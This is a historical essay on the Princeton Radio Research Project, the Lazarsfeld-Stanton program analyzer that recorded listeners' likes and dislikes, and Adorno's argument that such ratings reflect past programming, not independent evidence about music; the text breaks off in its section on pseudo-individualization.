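# Adorno's quarrel with Lazarsfeld over measuring radio listeners' likes and dislikes

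## What was the Princeton Radio Research Project, and why did it hire Adorno?

The Princeton Radio Research Project was a study of American radio listeners that began in September 1937 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Its director was Paul Lazarsfeld, a social scientist from Vienna who used questionnaires and statistics to find out what people liked and why they bought things. In 1938 Lazarsfeld brought over Theodor W. Adorno, a German philosopher and composer then in exile in England, to run the project's music research. The two men soon disagreed about method, including what a researcher learns about the music or the listeners when people report that they like a piece. Adorno's funding ran out before they settled the question. It now also applies to AI models, which companies train on people's ratings of their output.

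### Radio and its audience

Commercial broadcasting in the United States started in 1920. Ten years later, a household was more likely to have a radio than a telephone or a newspaper subscription (Schmidt, *Radio Reception and Theories of Society*, 2006). By 1939, 27 million of 32 million families had a set, according to Hullot-Kentor's introduction to *Current of Music* (2009), his edition of Adorno's radio writings.

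Listeners paid nothing for the programs because advertisers sponsored them on the national networks, chiefly the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) and the National Broadcasting Company (NBC). Newspapers could show advertisers how many copies they sold, but the networks had no comparable count of their listeners, so the industry relied on estimates. The Crossley ratings, a forerunner of the Nielsen ratings for television, came from telephone surveys in which interviewers asked households what they had been listening to. Such a figure, called an audience rating, estimates how many people had a program on, but does not measure whether they enjoyed it or even paid attention.

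Even estimates of audience size were unreliable. Frank Stanton, a psychology student at Ohio State University, doubted that people reported their own listening accurately. For his doctorate he built toaster-sized recorders that logged when a radio was switched on, put them in people's homes, and compared the logs with what the owners told him. CBS then hired him to do research, and he eventually became the network's president. In Columbia University's oral history interview *Frank Stanton*, he recalled that CBS cared about "circulation per se" and less than he had hoped about more detailed findings. One observer of the time, whom Schmidt quotes, said this was because business was so good that broadcasters saw no reason to pay for findings that might embarrass them.

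According to Fleck's *A Transatlantic History of the Social Sciences* (2011), music filled more than half the airtime of all American stations, and radio was the only medium that brought musical performances to a broad public, since records still played a minor role. Some of this music was classical. Hullot-Kentor cites a 1938 magazine report that four-fifths of American homes heard at least one symphonic or operatic broadcast a week. Enthusiasts liked to say that a farmer's wife could now hear Carnegie Hall concerts while doing her chores, but nobody had found out whether such listeners were paying attention or what they got out of the music.

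### What the Rockefeller money was for

The Rockefeller Foundation gave Princeton University $67,000 to study the value of radio to listeners for two years beginning September 1, 1937, according to the foundation's *Annual Report 1937* (1937). The Rockefeller Archive Center's *War of the Worlds* puts that at more than $1 million in 2021 money. Schmidt gives the period as three years, and Stanton, in a part of his oral history published by Columbia University Libraries (2006), misremembered the amount as $75,000. Everyone involved hoped for more. Jung (2013), in *Das "Joch der Methode"*, describes a plan to spend two years developing methods and two more applying them, but the first grant covered only the first half.

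The project's stated aim was broad. The foundation wanted to know what role radio played in listeners' lives: who listened, when, to what, why, and with what effect. It pointed out that the industry's own research treated listeners mainly as potential buyers of the advertised products, so little was known about them as individuals with their own needs.

John Marshall, the officer in the foundation's humanities division behind the grant, also had a more political purpose. *Data dependencies and funding prospects* (Pooley, 2021) traces it to the Communications Act of 1934, which gave the commercial networks a victory over educational broadcasters after a bitter fight. Marshall wanted to reconcile the networks with the more moderate educators, and he hoped listener data would convince CBS and NBC that edifying programs didn't threaten their profits. He therefore needed the networks' support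 from the start. A committee of industry representatives and moderate educators reviewed the project, Stanton had co-written the proposal while working for CBS, and both networks supplied data.

In exchange for this cooperation, the foundation approved a charter that limited the project to studying audiences within the existing commercial system. Researchers could ask why people listened to a program, but not who had decided to air it or whether advertisers should pay for radio at all.

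Schmidt and Pooley disagree about how much this limit mattered in practice. Schmidt thinks the Rockefeller money meant that the researchers mostly did not have to worry about embarrassing the industry, although their need for data gave them a reason to stay useful to it. Pooley thinks the project's ties to the networks ruled out criticism of the industry, and the case of James Rorty is good evidence for his view. In 1938 Lazarsfeld hired Rorty, a poet and fierce critic of advertising, to help with a study of radio commentators. Rorty kept interviewing the commentators themselves and other people who made the programs. By May Lazarsfeld was complaining to colleagues that somebody had to make Rorty see that "we are running a listener project", and in 1939 he cut off Rorty's pay. This may not have been the only reason, because Lazarsfeld also accused Rorty of lying about his hours, but the complaint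 about studying production came first.

### Lazarsfeld takes charge

Lazarsfeld had no part in designing the project. Stanton wrote the proposal with Hadley Cantril, a psychologist and co-author of *The Psychology of Radio* (1935), and typed it on Cantril's letterhead because Stanton had no academic post. When the money arrived, both men were too busy to run the project. The sociologist Robert Lynd and the pollster George Gallup each recommended Lazarsfeld, whose background was very different from that of a CBS executive.

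Lazarsfeld was born in Vienna in 1901, trained as a mathematician but thought of himself as a psychologist, and came to the United States in 1933 on a Rockefeller fellowship (Sills 1987, *Paul F. Lazarsfeld*). According to Malherek (2022), in *A Socialism of Empiricism, Not Ideology*, the leaders of Austrian social democracy were regular guests in his mother's salon, and as a teenager he smuggled manuscripts out of prison for one of them. He found his calling when a socialist youth leader was using a batch of questionnaires as a source of colorful quotations. Lazarsfeld got his friends to count the answers instead, which revealed patterns that no single quotation could show.

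Anti-Semitism at the University of Vienna left Lazarsfeld with little chance of a professorship, so he set up a research center funded largely by commercial contracts. It carried out about forty consumer studies between 1927 and 1933, on subjects such as how people chose shoes and tea. It also produced what Schmidt calls the first quantitative study of radio listening from a social-psychological point of view. Malherek argues that Lazarsfeld saw no betrayal of socialism in this work. The contracts paid for researchers, and the results showed how working people lived.

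Malherek stresses that Lazarsfeld was looking for motives that respondents were not fully aware of, and that he thought a pattern of behavior could reveal more than a stated preference. Lazarsfeld and Stanton later built the program analyzer, a machine with one button for like and another for dislike, but even then the researchers used the record as a starting point for interviews.

Lazarsfeld was on vacation in the Austrian Alps in August 1937 when he received a telegram from Cantril offering him $7,000 a year to direct the project. According to Fleck's account of the bargaining, Lazarsfeld cared little for Princeton's prestige and meant to keep the research center he had founded at the University of Newark, in an industrial city in New Jersey. Cantril gave in and told the foundation that Newark would be a convenient testing ground. Marshall accepted the new director on condition that Cantril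 and Stanton stay on as associate directors, as Stanton recalled in another part of the interviews from Columbia University Libraries (2006). The Princeton Radio Research Project did its work in an old brewery in Newark, though its postal address was at Princeton.

By New Year 1938 Lazarsfeld had a fifteen-page research plan. It was more a loose collection of possible studies than a design, but in it he chose music, book-reading, news and politics as the first four fields. Jung quotes a program memorandum from the same period in which Lazarsfeld described the project as "essentially a service organization", one that helps others choose and reach their goals and does not have to set any itself. He later called this kind of work administrative research, meaning research that serves the purposes of an agency such as a broadcaster or a government office.

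### Why Adorno?

Lazarsfeld chose Adorno for the music study, though Adorno had never done this sort of work. In 1937 Adorno was 34 and still went by his father's surname, Wiesengrund. He had lectured in philosophy at the University of Frankfurt until the Nazis took away his right to teach. After three years in England, he was working on a second doctorate at Oxford, which he hoped would get him a British university job. He knew music as a composer and, according to a biographical note in the project's volume *Radio Research 1941* (1941), as a former co-editor of the Viennese magazine *Anbruch*.

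Adorno also belonged to the circle around Max Horkheimer. Horkheimer's Institute for Social Research, a group of left-wing scholars strongly influenced by Marx, had moved from Frankfurt to New York after Hitler came to power. Lazarsfeld had worked on some of the institute's studies and had met Adorno in Paris in the summer of 1937. Hiring him would please Horkheimer, but Fleck is convinced from the letters that it was more than a favor. Lazarsfeld had read Adorno's essay on the social position of music in the institute's journal and wanted more work like it. He was also pleased with the cost, telling his co-directors that a foreigner like this cost half as much as an equally good American.

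Jung adds another reason. Lazarsfeld wanted part of the project to look at radio within American culture and society as a whole, and he expected the results to be controversial. He thought music was the safest subject for this, because the public was least likely to be suspicious of it.

Horkheimer relayed the offer to Adorno by telegram on October 20, 1937. It included a part-time job with the radio project and a guaranteed income of $400 a month for two years. Adorno would spend the other half of his time on the institute's work, including a study of dialectical materialism that he and Horkheimer had long planned. He wired back the next day that he was ready to come, but he was not happy about it. Hullot-Kentor quotes a letter from Adorno to his friend, the critic Walter Benjamin, saying that leaving meant he might never see his mother again.

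Adorno didn't trust his new employer either. He suspected that Lazarsfeld was jealous of his standing with the institute and had proposed him for the job so that Horkheimer would owe Lazarsfeld a favor. He also worried that the institute would take on more "positivist" baggage, by which he meant the belief that researchers should follow the model of natural science and study only what they can observe and measure. Horkheimer told Adorno that his theory about Lazarsfeld's motives was pure fantasy, and that Lazarsfeld expected something decisive from him.

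### What each man expected

On November 29, Lazarsfeld explained that he wanted the music section to be a "hunting-ground for the 'European approach'", with more theory and more pessimism about technical progress than American research usually had. He had read enough of Adorno to know roughly what to expect. But Adorno would have to turn his theoretical ideas into an empirical research problem, and somebody would then have to do the fieldwork.

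Adorno answered from London on January 24, 1938, with a long list of questions and theses. He assured Lazarsfeld that his theoretical attitude did not make him hostile to empirical research, and that the concept of experience was becoming more central to his thinking. Jung shows that this apparent agreement was closer to a misunderstanding. Lazarsfeld used "empirical" to mean research that counts things, while Adorno used it in the older philosophical sense, which covers whatever a person learns by close attention to the object, including a trained musician's attention to a score.

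Adorno and Lazarsfeld also already disagreed about what to study. Adorno agreed to use some of Lazarsfeld's methods for studying audiences, but he insisted that the decisive information was in the "relations of production on which consumption depends". The phrase comes from Marx. Applied to radio, it means studying the people who own the stations, pay for the programs and make the music before asking listeners for their opinions. The charter had ruled this out. Lazarsfeld reminded Adorno that studying musicians and production was off-limits, and that the basic terms of the Rockefeller agreement were "still binding for us".

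Adorno and his wife Gretel landed in New York on February 26, 1938. *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination* recounts that he had taken the job without knowing what Americans meant by a research "project." The project was housed in a converted brewery and seemed strange to him. It reminded him of the Nature Theater of Oklahoma, the vast enterprise with a place for every applicant in Kafka's novel about an immigrant in America.

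## How did the program analyzer record what listeners liked and disliked?

Around the time Adorno arrived in Newark, Lazarsfeld and Stanton were developing the program analyzer, which recorded people's reactions to a radio program while they listened to it. Each listener held a green button in one hand and a red button in the other. They pressed green for as long as they liked what they heard and red for as long as they disliked it, and pens marked each press on a moving strip of paper. Most people called the machine the Lazarsfeld-Stanton program analyzer, though according to Schmidt, CBS put Stanton's name first.

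Stanton recalled in his Columbia University oral history that the idea for the program analyzer came up one Saturday in 1937 or 1938, in Cantril's office. Lazarsfeld picked up a desk calendar and suggested that listeners could turn a page at every click of a metronome and mark the page if they disliked what was playing. He had tried something similar in Vienna in a study of popular music. Stanton thought this was no way to do research, because people would have to watch a metronome and turn pages while trying to follow the program. The recorders from his doctorate already used moving tape, so he proposed letting a machine keep the time. Elsewhere in the interviews, he said he had been generous in sharing the credit, because the finished device had only a time line in common with Lazarsfeld's calendar.

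The time line made the program analyzer more useful than a questionnaire. Hollonquist and Suchman explain in *Listening to the Listener*, a chapter of *Radio Research 1942–1943*, that people who filled in a form after a program gave only a general opinion of it. They remembered a few of its many ingredients, and they remembered the end better than the beginning. Researchers could have stopped the program every few minutes to ask questions, but then nobody would have been listening normally.

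### A test session

One analyzer could record ten listeners at a time. Each listener had one pen for likes and another for dislikes, and two other pens marked the seconds and minutes. While a listener held down the like or dislike button, the matching pen stayed an eighth of an inch out of line. If the listener pressed neither button, both pens ran straight, and the researchers counted this as indifference. Because they played recordings, they could repeat the same program for as many groups of ten as they wanted.

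Before a session, the researchers studied the recording and decided what they wanted to learn. A sponsor might be worried about the commercials, for example, or a producer about the sound effects. The researchers then recruited people who resembled the program's likely audience, seated them comfortably in a studio and hid the machine from view. The listeners kept the buttons in their laps so that nobody could see what the others were pressing. After a demonstration and a practice run, the researchers told them to "just relax and listen".

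When the program ended, the listeners filled in a questionnaire about themselves and what they thought of it. The interviewer then took the tape off the machine, put it on the wall and went through it with the group, while a stenographer wrote down the answers. Hollonquist and Suchman recommended starting with a general question, such as what a particular listener thought of the program, before asking about the places where many people had pressed a button. If someone said she would have turned off the radio during a scene, the interviewer could ask for a show of hands.

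The tape on the wall also helped when some listeners denied having pressed the red button because they didn't want to admit to a minority opinion in front of the group. Others couldn't remember why they had pressed it, so the researchers played that part of the recording again. Asking listeners how to improve a program was no use, since most of them had never thought about how programs are made.

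Stanton considered the interviewing more important than the machine. He said in the Columbia University interviews that there was "no magic in the recording mechanism", except that it located each change of opinion. People off the street often couldn't explain what they thought of a program. But if an interviewer pointed out that they had switched from liking to disliking it at one minute and thirteen seconds, they might remember that the announcer had come on then.

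### Reading a program profile

The researchers added up everyone's likes and dislikes at each moment and drew them as a graph called the program profile. Time ran from left to right, with likes plotted above a zero line and dislikes below it. The profiles in the chapter usually have one entry for every six seconds.

One of them comes from a comedy for teenagers about a girl called Ann, her boyfriend Danny and her rival Harriet (the researchers changed the names). The test group was 49 students of grammar school or high school age. At the start of the second scene, five minutes into the program, there were 25 likes and 8 dislikes. Twenty-four seconds later there were 20 likes and 14 dislikes. The number of people pressing nothing stayed at around 15 or 16, but the lead of likes over dislikes fell from 17 to 6.

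These totals can't show whether a few listeners had changed sides or a larger number had moved in both directions. The researchers had to go back to the tape to find out, because it had separate lines for every listener. They needed the interviews to learn why opinion had shifted. Harriet giggles at the beginning of this scene, and the boys in particular found it childish. The likes climbed to a peak when Ann then explained her techniques for becoming popular.

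The rest of the profile was useful to a producer. These listeners put up with commercials that were sung or acted out, but a plain sales talk of 24 seconds made dislikes peak and likes fall steeply. They lost interest when Ann discussed her problems with her family, and regained it when the three teenagers met at the drugstore. There was also a sudden drop at 15:20 because somebody was changing the record.

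Researchers could also use profiles to compare different kinds of listeners. For a wartime drama about Yugoslav resistance fighters, they separated listeners with close relatives in the armed forces from those without. Both groups reacted similarly to the first nineteen parts of the program. Then a narrator described an army of clerks, plumbers and dentists, "people like you and me", and approval rose far more among those with relatives in the services. Hollonquist and Suchman thought the description reassured these listeners that civilians could help to win the war. The explanation is plausible, but only 16 of the 59 listeners had such relatives, so two or three people could have moved the group's curve a good deal.

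Another test compared fans of "hot jazz" with fans of "sweet swing" as they listened to popular recordings. During a series of solos, the jazz fans kept pressing green while the swing fans pressed red. The researchers concluded that replacing the trombone break with a good vocal of a minute or two would have won over many of the swing fans without necessarily losing the jazz fans. They were predicting reactions to a record they had not played. The example shows how easily the method led from describing people's tastes to suggesting how musicians should change the music.

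### Turning the buttons into a score

The researchers compared whole programs, or long sections of them, using an average attitude score that combined likes, dislikes and indifference into one number. The score could range from −3.19, if a group of listeners held down the red button throughout the broadcast, to +3.19, if they held down the green button throughout.

Hollonquist and Suchman give this range for what they call a "trichometric" score, but they give no formula. They took the method from a 1940 paper in *Sociometry* by Lazarsfeld and W. S. Robinson on the properties and psychological meaning of the three answers "like, no opinion, dislike". The score can't have been a plain average that counts a like as +1, a dislike as −1 and indifference as zero, because such an average could never go above 1.

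A score of zero could mean either that everyone was indifferent or that likes and dislikes were equal in number. So a program that left forty people indifferent could get the same score as one that twenty people liked and twenty disliked, although a broadcaster would presumably want to treat the two differently.

This was a practical problem because likes and dislikes did not always move in opposite directions. The researchers ranked the parts of various programs by number of likes and again by number of dislikes, then compared the two rankings with a correlation, which is +1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlations should have been close to −1 if dislike were simply the opposite of like, but they ranged from −.37 to +.47. In some programs, then, the parts that attracted more likes also tended to attract more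 dislikes. Hollonquist and Suchman recognized this as a split audience and sensibly advised researchers to look at both curves, though the single score makes that advice easy to ignore.

### Would another group give the same result?

The researchers tested the device's reliability by playing the same program to different groups of similar people. Four groups of 45 listeners each heard a program made up of drama and news. When the researchers ranked its parts by popularity in each group, the correlations between groups ranged from .60 to .80. The correlation was .91 for two groups of 40 who heard a variety show and .74 for two groups of 35 who heard a drama. For three other programs, a split-halves test, which compares one half of a set of results with the other, gave correlations of .95 to .99.

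These respectable figures support the claim that a few dozen listeners could identify the more and less popular parts of a program. The evidence for very small groups is weaker than it looks. For a variety show with 80 listeners, the researchers reported that a sample of 25 agreed with the full group at .90 and a sample of 65 at .98. But they drew these samples from the same 80 people, so the sample of 65 made up most of the group it was compared with and could hardly have disagreed with it. The drama shows the difficulty better, because a sample of 25 of its 70 listeners reached only .69 even with this advantage. Hollonquist and Suchman did warn that small samples were good enough for the major sections of a program but not for small details within them.

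What the pens recorded also depended partly on who was holding the buttons. Some listeners held one down for the whole program, and others never pressed at all. People who made many short presses in the first fifteen minutes of a show tended to do the same in the second fifteen. In one drama, educated listeners averaged five more likes and seven more dislikes than less educated ones. The researchers suspected that the educated listeners were better at making distinctions, or more critical, but admitted that the program may have appealed to them less.

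Listeners also needed time to react. When a group heard a program again, the peaks in its profile came 6.8 seconds earlier on average, partly because people knew what was coming. On a graph with an entry every six seconds, a reaction during the first hearing could therefore easily appear one entry late.

### Did the scores mean anything?

A device can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing, so the researchers also had to show that it was valid. They preferred to do this by changing a program according to the test results and then testing it again. One wartime series opened with a proclamation in German that lasted more than thirty seconds. Some listeners thought they had tuned in to a foreign station, others thought they were hearing Hitler, and about half said they would have switched off. That opening scored −.40, while an English opening in the next broadcast they tested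 scored +.57. A shorter one that began with Beethoven's Fifth, whose rhythm is Morse code for the V in "victory", scored +.95.

Americans in wartime plausibly did prefer Beethoven to an unexplained German speech, but the result is somewhat circular as evidence for the machine, since the only proof that the new opening was better came from the same buttons. It is also hard to tell which change produced which gain, because elsewhere in the chapter Hollonquist and Suchman describe a broadcast in this series that began with the Beethoven theme but still had German in its introduction.

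They also compared the scores with what people wrote on the questionnaire afterward:

| Opinion of the program | Average attitude score |
|---|---|
| Very interested | 1.28 |
| Interested | 0.85 |
| Indifferent | 0.67 |
| Bored | −0.07 |

The scores fall in the expected order, so the buttons and the questionnaire were picking up some of the same opinions. But zero was supposed to mark indifference, and people who called themselves indifferent scored well above it. Even those who said they would turn the program off at home averaged +.10. A score on its own is therefore weak evidence of whether people would keep listening, and comparisons between programs or groups are easier to trust.

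Regular listeners to a news program averaged +1.00, compared with +.34 for other people. This is somewhat better evidence because it connects the buttons with what people did at home, although the researchers still relied on listeners' own reports of their habits.

Stanton remembered that CBS at one point claimed an 85 percent success rate in picking programs. He explained in the Columbia University interviews that this claim was flawed because CBS never broadcast the programs it rejected, so nobody could know whether some would have become bigger hits than the ones it chose. CBS had found listeners outside New York by asking for volunteers on the air, and Stanton knew that these volunteers differed from the people who didn't reply.

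### The serial that lost its hymns

The most impressive result in the chapter comes from a serial that mixed rural gossip, old sayings and homely philosophy with old-time songs, hymns and spirituals. Because its format stayed the same, the researchers could test an episode, recommend changes and see what happened later.

The researchers found that only listeners who were inclined to be religious thoroughly enjoyed the hymns, while the others strongly objected to them. Everyone liked the old-time songs, so the researchers recommended cutting the hymns, or at least reducing their number, in favor of songs with broader appeal. The first two episodes had each scored .48. A later one, with only two hymns and otherwise old-time songs, scored .66. The musical parts, scored separately, also improved, and even the two remaining religious songs did better than any in the earlier episodes.

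The hymns were the first of several things to change. Listeners complained about "chit-chat" that slowed down the story. The characters were so regional that they seemed strange to people from elsewhere, so the researchers advised giving them a more general background. The emphasis on old people and their memories appealed much more to older listeners than to young ones, and over time the characters became younger. The homespun philosophy stayed because it had scored well in every test, as had references to the war.

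After these changes, the serial's audience rating more than doubled. The rating came from outside the test studio, so it is much stronger evidence than a rise in the score from .48 to .66, which still left the program far below the maximum of 3.19.

Even so, the growth doesn't prove that the program analyzer doubled the audience. Hollonquist and Suchman don't report how long the growth took or how similar programs did over the same period. Because so many things changed, the effect of removing hymns can't be separated from the effect of younger characters or less chit-chat. Hollonquist and Suchman were also promoting the device to broadcasters, so they had reason to pick their best case. They were modest about the machine's role, though, and wrote that "audience research does not make a program".

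But if the changes did cause the increase, the program succeeded by becoming less religious, less rural and less old, and the people who had most enjoyed the hymns got fewer of them. The average score could not show whether the original program had meant more to those listeners than the new one did to everybody else. A network that sold advertising had little reason to mind. Adorno's objection went well beyond this serial, because he doubted that even the majority's likes were basic evidence about music.

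### What did it mean to press "dislike"?

The main limit that Hollonquist and Suchman admitted was that two people could press the same button for different reasons. They generally took green to mean that a listener wanted to hear more and red to mean that they wanted to turn off the radio. This interpretation failed for villains. Writers of melodrama deliberately create unpleasant characters, and a listener who hates the villain may press red while following the story with great interest. The harder they pressed red, the less likely they might be to switch off, because they would want to hear the villain defeated and would end up pressing green.

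Harriet, the rival in the teenage comedy, shows the difficulty. Listeners disliked her giggling, and they criticized her again in the interviews about later scenes. But some of the program's highest peaks of approval came when Ann set a trap for her and when she spoiled her own success by calling Danny a sissy. A producer who looked only at the red marks might have cut Harriet and ruined the plot.

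The researchers thought they could solve this by asking people why they had pressed a button, or by giving clearer instructions beforehand. Interviews probably did identify most of the cases where listeners were reacting to a villain. Instructions worked less well. In one experiment, some listeners judged whether they liked each part of a program while others judged whether it interested them, and the two profiles differed only slightly. Listeners seemed to choose which question to answer according to the type of program. They judged music by whether they liked it and news by whether it interested them, and during a discussion they mostly pressed green for speakers they agreed with.

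In another experiment, people were asked to react only to a drama's content or only to its production, such as music and sound effects. Again the instructions made almost no difference. Stanton recalled in the Columbia University interviews that the reasons people gave afterward fell into these two categories, form and content. If so, listeners could separate the two much better when talking about their reactions than when pressing the buttons.

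Even pressing neither button, which counted as indifference, was ambiguous. No more than 32 percent of listeners in any one test used both buttons, and many of the rest used only one. One listener never touched the green button and just let go of the red one when the program improved. Pressing nothing meant approval for this listener, but disapproval for a fan who pressed green most of the time. Among regular listeners to one type of program, the correlation between likes and indifference was −.98, so the parts that got fewer likes got more indifference and not necessarily more dislikes. The average score presumably treated all of this indifference as neutral, since complete indifference came out as zero.

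To offer more choices, the researchers tried a five-point scale, on which listeners jiggled a button to show an extreme like or dislike. The results were fairly similar to those from the three-choice scale, with a correlation of .76, but the extra work got in the way of listening. The researchers went back to three choices because they wanted the studio to feel as much like home as possible, though they admitted it never quite could. Listeners often began their explanations with "Well, if I were at home". The researchers took this as a sign that people were judging as they would at home, but it also suggests that listeners were still aware of being in a studio.

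A later classroom experiment ran into the same problem of meaning. Schmidt describes how researchers tried several pairs of answers with a slightly more complicated version of the device, in work that Delbert Miller and Warren Philbrick published in 1953. Students could signal whether they understood the lesson, whether it was interesting, or whether it was important. The only pair of answers that gave consistent results was "I am getting what I want" and "I am not getting what I want". Schmidt concludes that the device responded to the immediate wants of the person being tested and couldn't easily help testers with goals of their own. That seems right for a teacher, whose students may be getting what they want without learning anything. The limitation mattered much less to CBS, which wanted to know what people would keep listening to.

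### CBS, advertisers and the army

Stanton set up a section for testing programs in the CBS research department, which later took the analyzer to the West Coast and into television. Managers loved the analyzer because it was supposed to identify hits in advance, while writers and producers hated having somebody judge their work. In the Columbia University interviews, Stanton remembered inviting the radio writer Norman Corwin, who despised research of any kind, to sit in on a session with the buttons. Corwin came away a little less hostile.

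On one point Stanton ended up closer to the writers, since he thought good plays and programs began with a writer's idea. The analyzer could only test a finished program, and he never used it to test an idea. He told his interviewer from Columbia University that no consumer study would have produced the idea of an electric starter for cars, because drivers took it for granted that they had to crank the engine by hand.

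Starting in 1943, Schmidt writes, the advertising agency McCann-Erickson regularly paid Lazarsfeld for what was supposed to be sole use of the machine, although nobody could patent it and others used it anyway. During the war, the army wanted to know whether Frank Capra's *Why We Fight* films worked on soldiers, and Lazarsfeld's office tested them under the direction of the sociologist Robert Merton. According to Schmidt, Merton remembered that Capra thought he was reaching ordinary people, but the young men "didn't know what he was talking about". The device was probably most useful here, because the army had a purpose of its own and could use the reactions to find where a film was failing.

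*Studying Real-Time Audience Responses to Political Messages* (Coleman, Moss and Martinez-Perez, 2018) describes another film test from the 1940s, in which Adolf Sturmthal and Alberta Curtis showed two films to about 200 people. The researchers could accurately predict how the audience would judge the rest of each film from the reactions to its first third.

Later devices based on the analyzer used dials instead of buttons. Mitchell (2015), in *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot*, traces the meters that now measure reactions to televised political debates back to the original machine, nicknamed "Little Annie". He also reports that the researcher John Baggaley, who used a later system of this kind, had to stop a television producer from firing a presenter on the spot over low ratings for visual appeal. Baggaley pointed out that the presenter might still be a good educator.

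Broadcasters in several countries have shown the averaged reactions on screen during debates as a moving line called "the worm". Coleman and colleagues object that it shows only whether a small panel approves, not why. Hollonquist and Suchman had the same worry about their own profiles, so they put the tape on the wall and asked listeners for their reasons. Broadcasters show the worm live, before anyone can question the panel.

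## Why did Adorno refuse to treat listeners' likes as basic evidence?

When Hollonquist and Suchman asked people why they had pressed a button, the listeners mostly mentioned things in the program, such as Harriet's giggling or a dull commercial. Adorno thought the more important causes lay outside the program. He believed people liked a song largely because the music industry had played it to them many times and accustomed them to similar songs. A broadcaster who counted likes would therefore be measuring the effects of earlier broadcasts, and couldn't use the count to show that listeners had wanted those broadcasts in the first place.

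### What Adorno wrote about likes, and when

Adorno's best-known remarks about the push-button machine come from a memoir written long after his time with the project, *Scientific Experiences of a European Scholar in America*, published in Fleming and Bailyn's *The Intellectual Migration* (1969). As *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination* recounts, Adorno objected to using the buttons to study musical taste. He also recalled the demand that he "measure culture", and his conclusion that culture was precisely what ruled out a mentality capable of measuring it. He used the button as an example again in his *Introduction to the Sociology of Music*, from the 1960s.

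These are recollections from about thirty years later, so they can't show what Adorno thought of the machine in 1938. He may have had little evidence to judge it by at the time. According to Time's *Radio*, Lazarsfeld and Stanton disclosed the results of their "dingus" only later, when Lazarsfeld's office belonged to Columbia University.

The texts from the project years are better evidence. Adorno's 161-page memorandum "Music in Radio" is dated June 26, 1938, four months after he landed in New York. Carone (2011) quotes several passages from it in *A face historica de "On Popular Music"*. Adorno wrote that collecting facts and generalizing from them statistically wasn't enough, because even the most empirical methods rest on theoretical assumptions. He thought it naive to treat listeners' reactions as the absolute source of knowledge. They were important, but as the endpoint of the research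 rather than its starting point. He wanted new methods for studying what lay behind people's likes and dislikes, including how the industry's influence became harder to see as it grew stronger.

Adorno made a similar objection in a 1940 talk to his colleagues, which The Kenyon Review published in 1945 as *A Social Critique of Radio Music*. He said that much radio research gave several groups different treatments, observed their reactions and recommended whichever treatment had the desired effect. Researchers later did something close to this with the serial that lost its hymns. But Adorno didn't mention the program analyzer in the talk or in *On Popular Music*, a long essay he published in 1941 with help from the sociologist George Simpson.

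Adorno wrote in *On Popular Music* that popular music "becomes a multiple-choice questionnaire", a description that would fit the machine well. It offered listeners two main types, sweet and swing, and encouraged them to cross out the one they disliked and check the one they liked. He thought this broke down indifference, because anyone who wanted to go on listening had to favor one or the other. In a review of *Current of Music*, Klett (2009) reads the comparison as an attack on the project itself, because the researcher's questionnaire repeated the choice that the industry had already imposed. So the objection to likes as evidence goes back to 1938, although the line about measuring culture comes from the memoir.

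### The argument, step by step

Adorno never set out the argument as a list, but it runs roughly as follows in his writings from 1938 to 1941:

1. What people like depends on the conditions they live in, including their work, their upbringing and the music they get to hear.
2. The music industry builds its songs on a familiar pattern and plays a chosen few of them over and over, until listeners know them.
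3. Listeners enjoy recognizing a song and mistake this enjoyment for a quality of the song.
4. A survey of likes therefore returns the effects of past programming, and broadcasters can't use it to justify that programming.

Adorno based the claim about living conditions mainly on work. He argued that people with monotonous, tiring jobs wanted relief from both boredom and effort in their free time. New music could relieve the boredom, but following it took effort. A hit song was a poor solution because it offered only a small stimulus within a pattern that listeners already knew. He conceded that the industry could shape people's tastes only because they "want this stuff", so its claim to be giving the public what it wanted wasn't simply a lie. But he thought the economic system that produced the songs had also produced the wish for them.

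Adorno offered very little evidence for this sweeping theory of why millions of people listened to dance bands. If he was right, people with less exhausting jobs should have had noticeably different tastes, or at least listened more attentively. He could have asked Lazarsfeld's staff to check this, since they were good at comparing groups of listeners.

*Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination* retells a story from Adorno's memoir in which a young woman on the project asked him whether he was an extrovert or an introvert. He took her question as a sign that questionnaires had taught her to think about living people in ready-made categories. But one colleague's casual question is weak evidence of how radio listeners think.

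He had slightly better evidence in the fan mail of an educational station in the rural Middle West. He told his colleagues, in the talk that The Kenyon Review printed, that he had read all the letters and found them enthusiastic but almost identical. The writers thanked the announcer for widening their musical horizon and condemned trashy jazz, often in the announcer's own words. None mentioned a particular piece. Adorno concluded that they were trying to prove they were cultured, and compared them to a customer who asks a baker for bread in the words of the advertisement.

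The letters show that people's reports of enjoyment can echo what they have heard on the air, but not that the enjoyment was false. Adorno considered whether the letter writers found music hard to talk about, but he rejected this explanation because he thought a person with a deep musical experience would sooner stammer than use a stock phrase. That may have been true of some people, but many others write thank-you letters in stock phrases and mean them.

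### Standardization

Adorno used the term "standardization" for building popular songs on a fixed pattern that listeners already know. The best-known rule, he said, was that the chorus had thirty-two bars and a range of one octave and one note. The subjects were standard too, such as mothers, home and laments for a lost girl. He considered the harmony most important. Each part of a song had to begin and end on the expected chords, so complications in between had no consequences.

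Adorno distinguished hit songs from good serious music by whether a listener could swap one detail for another, not by how simple the music was. He pointed out that stock jazz arrangements had more complicated rhythms than anything by Haydn or Mozart, and that the melody of the hit song "Deep Purple" had wider intervals than most of Haydn's. But he thought the opening of a hit's chorus could be replaced with the opening of countless other choruses and the song would make as much sense as before. He believed this was impossible in good serious music, and his separate objection to scoring a piece moment by moment depended on that claim.

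A listener already half knows a new song, which is important for Adorno's argument about likes. He wrote that "the composition hears for the listener", because anyone used to the pattern can follow a song without effort. Americans had learned this musical language from nursery rhymes, Sunday school hymns and the tunes they whistled on the way home. When they said a song sounded natural, they were partly reporting that it resembled what they had heard as children.

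Adorno's own history of these patterns suggests that the public had some influence over them. He wrote that publishers had once competed, and that when a song succeeded, hundreds of imitations followed. The features of the most successful songs gradually became rules. Later, a few large firms took over the rules and excluded anyone who broke them. He admitted that some of the demands the industry now enforced might originally have come from the public. If so, the standard pattern partly reflects what earlier listeners chose when they had more choice, possibly for reasons unrelated to plugging.

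### Pseudo-individualization

Adorno thought all hits were very alike, so he had to explain why listeners had favorites. His explanation was pseudo-individualization, by which he meant giving mass-produced culture an appearance of free choice. To sell without effort, a hit had to be basically the same as every other hit, but it also needed one distinguishing feature that people could remember.

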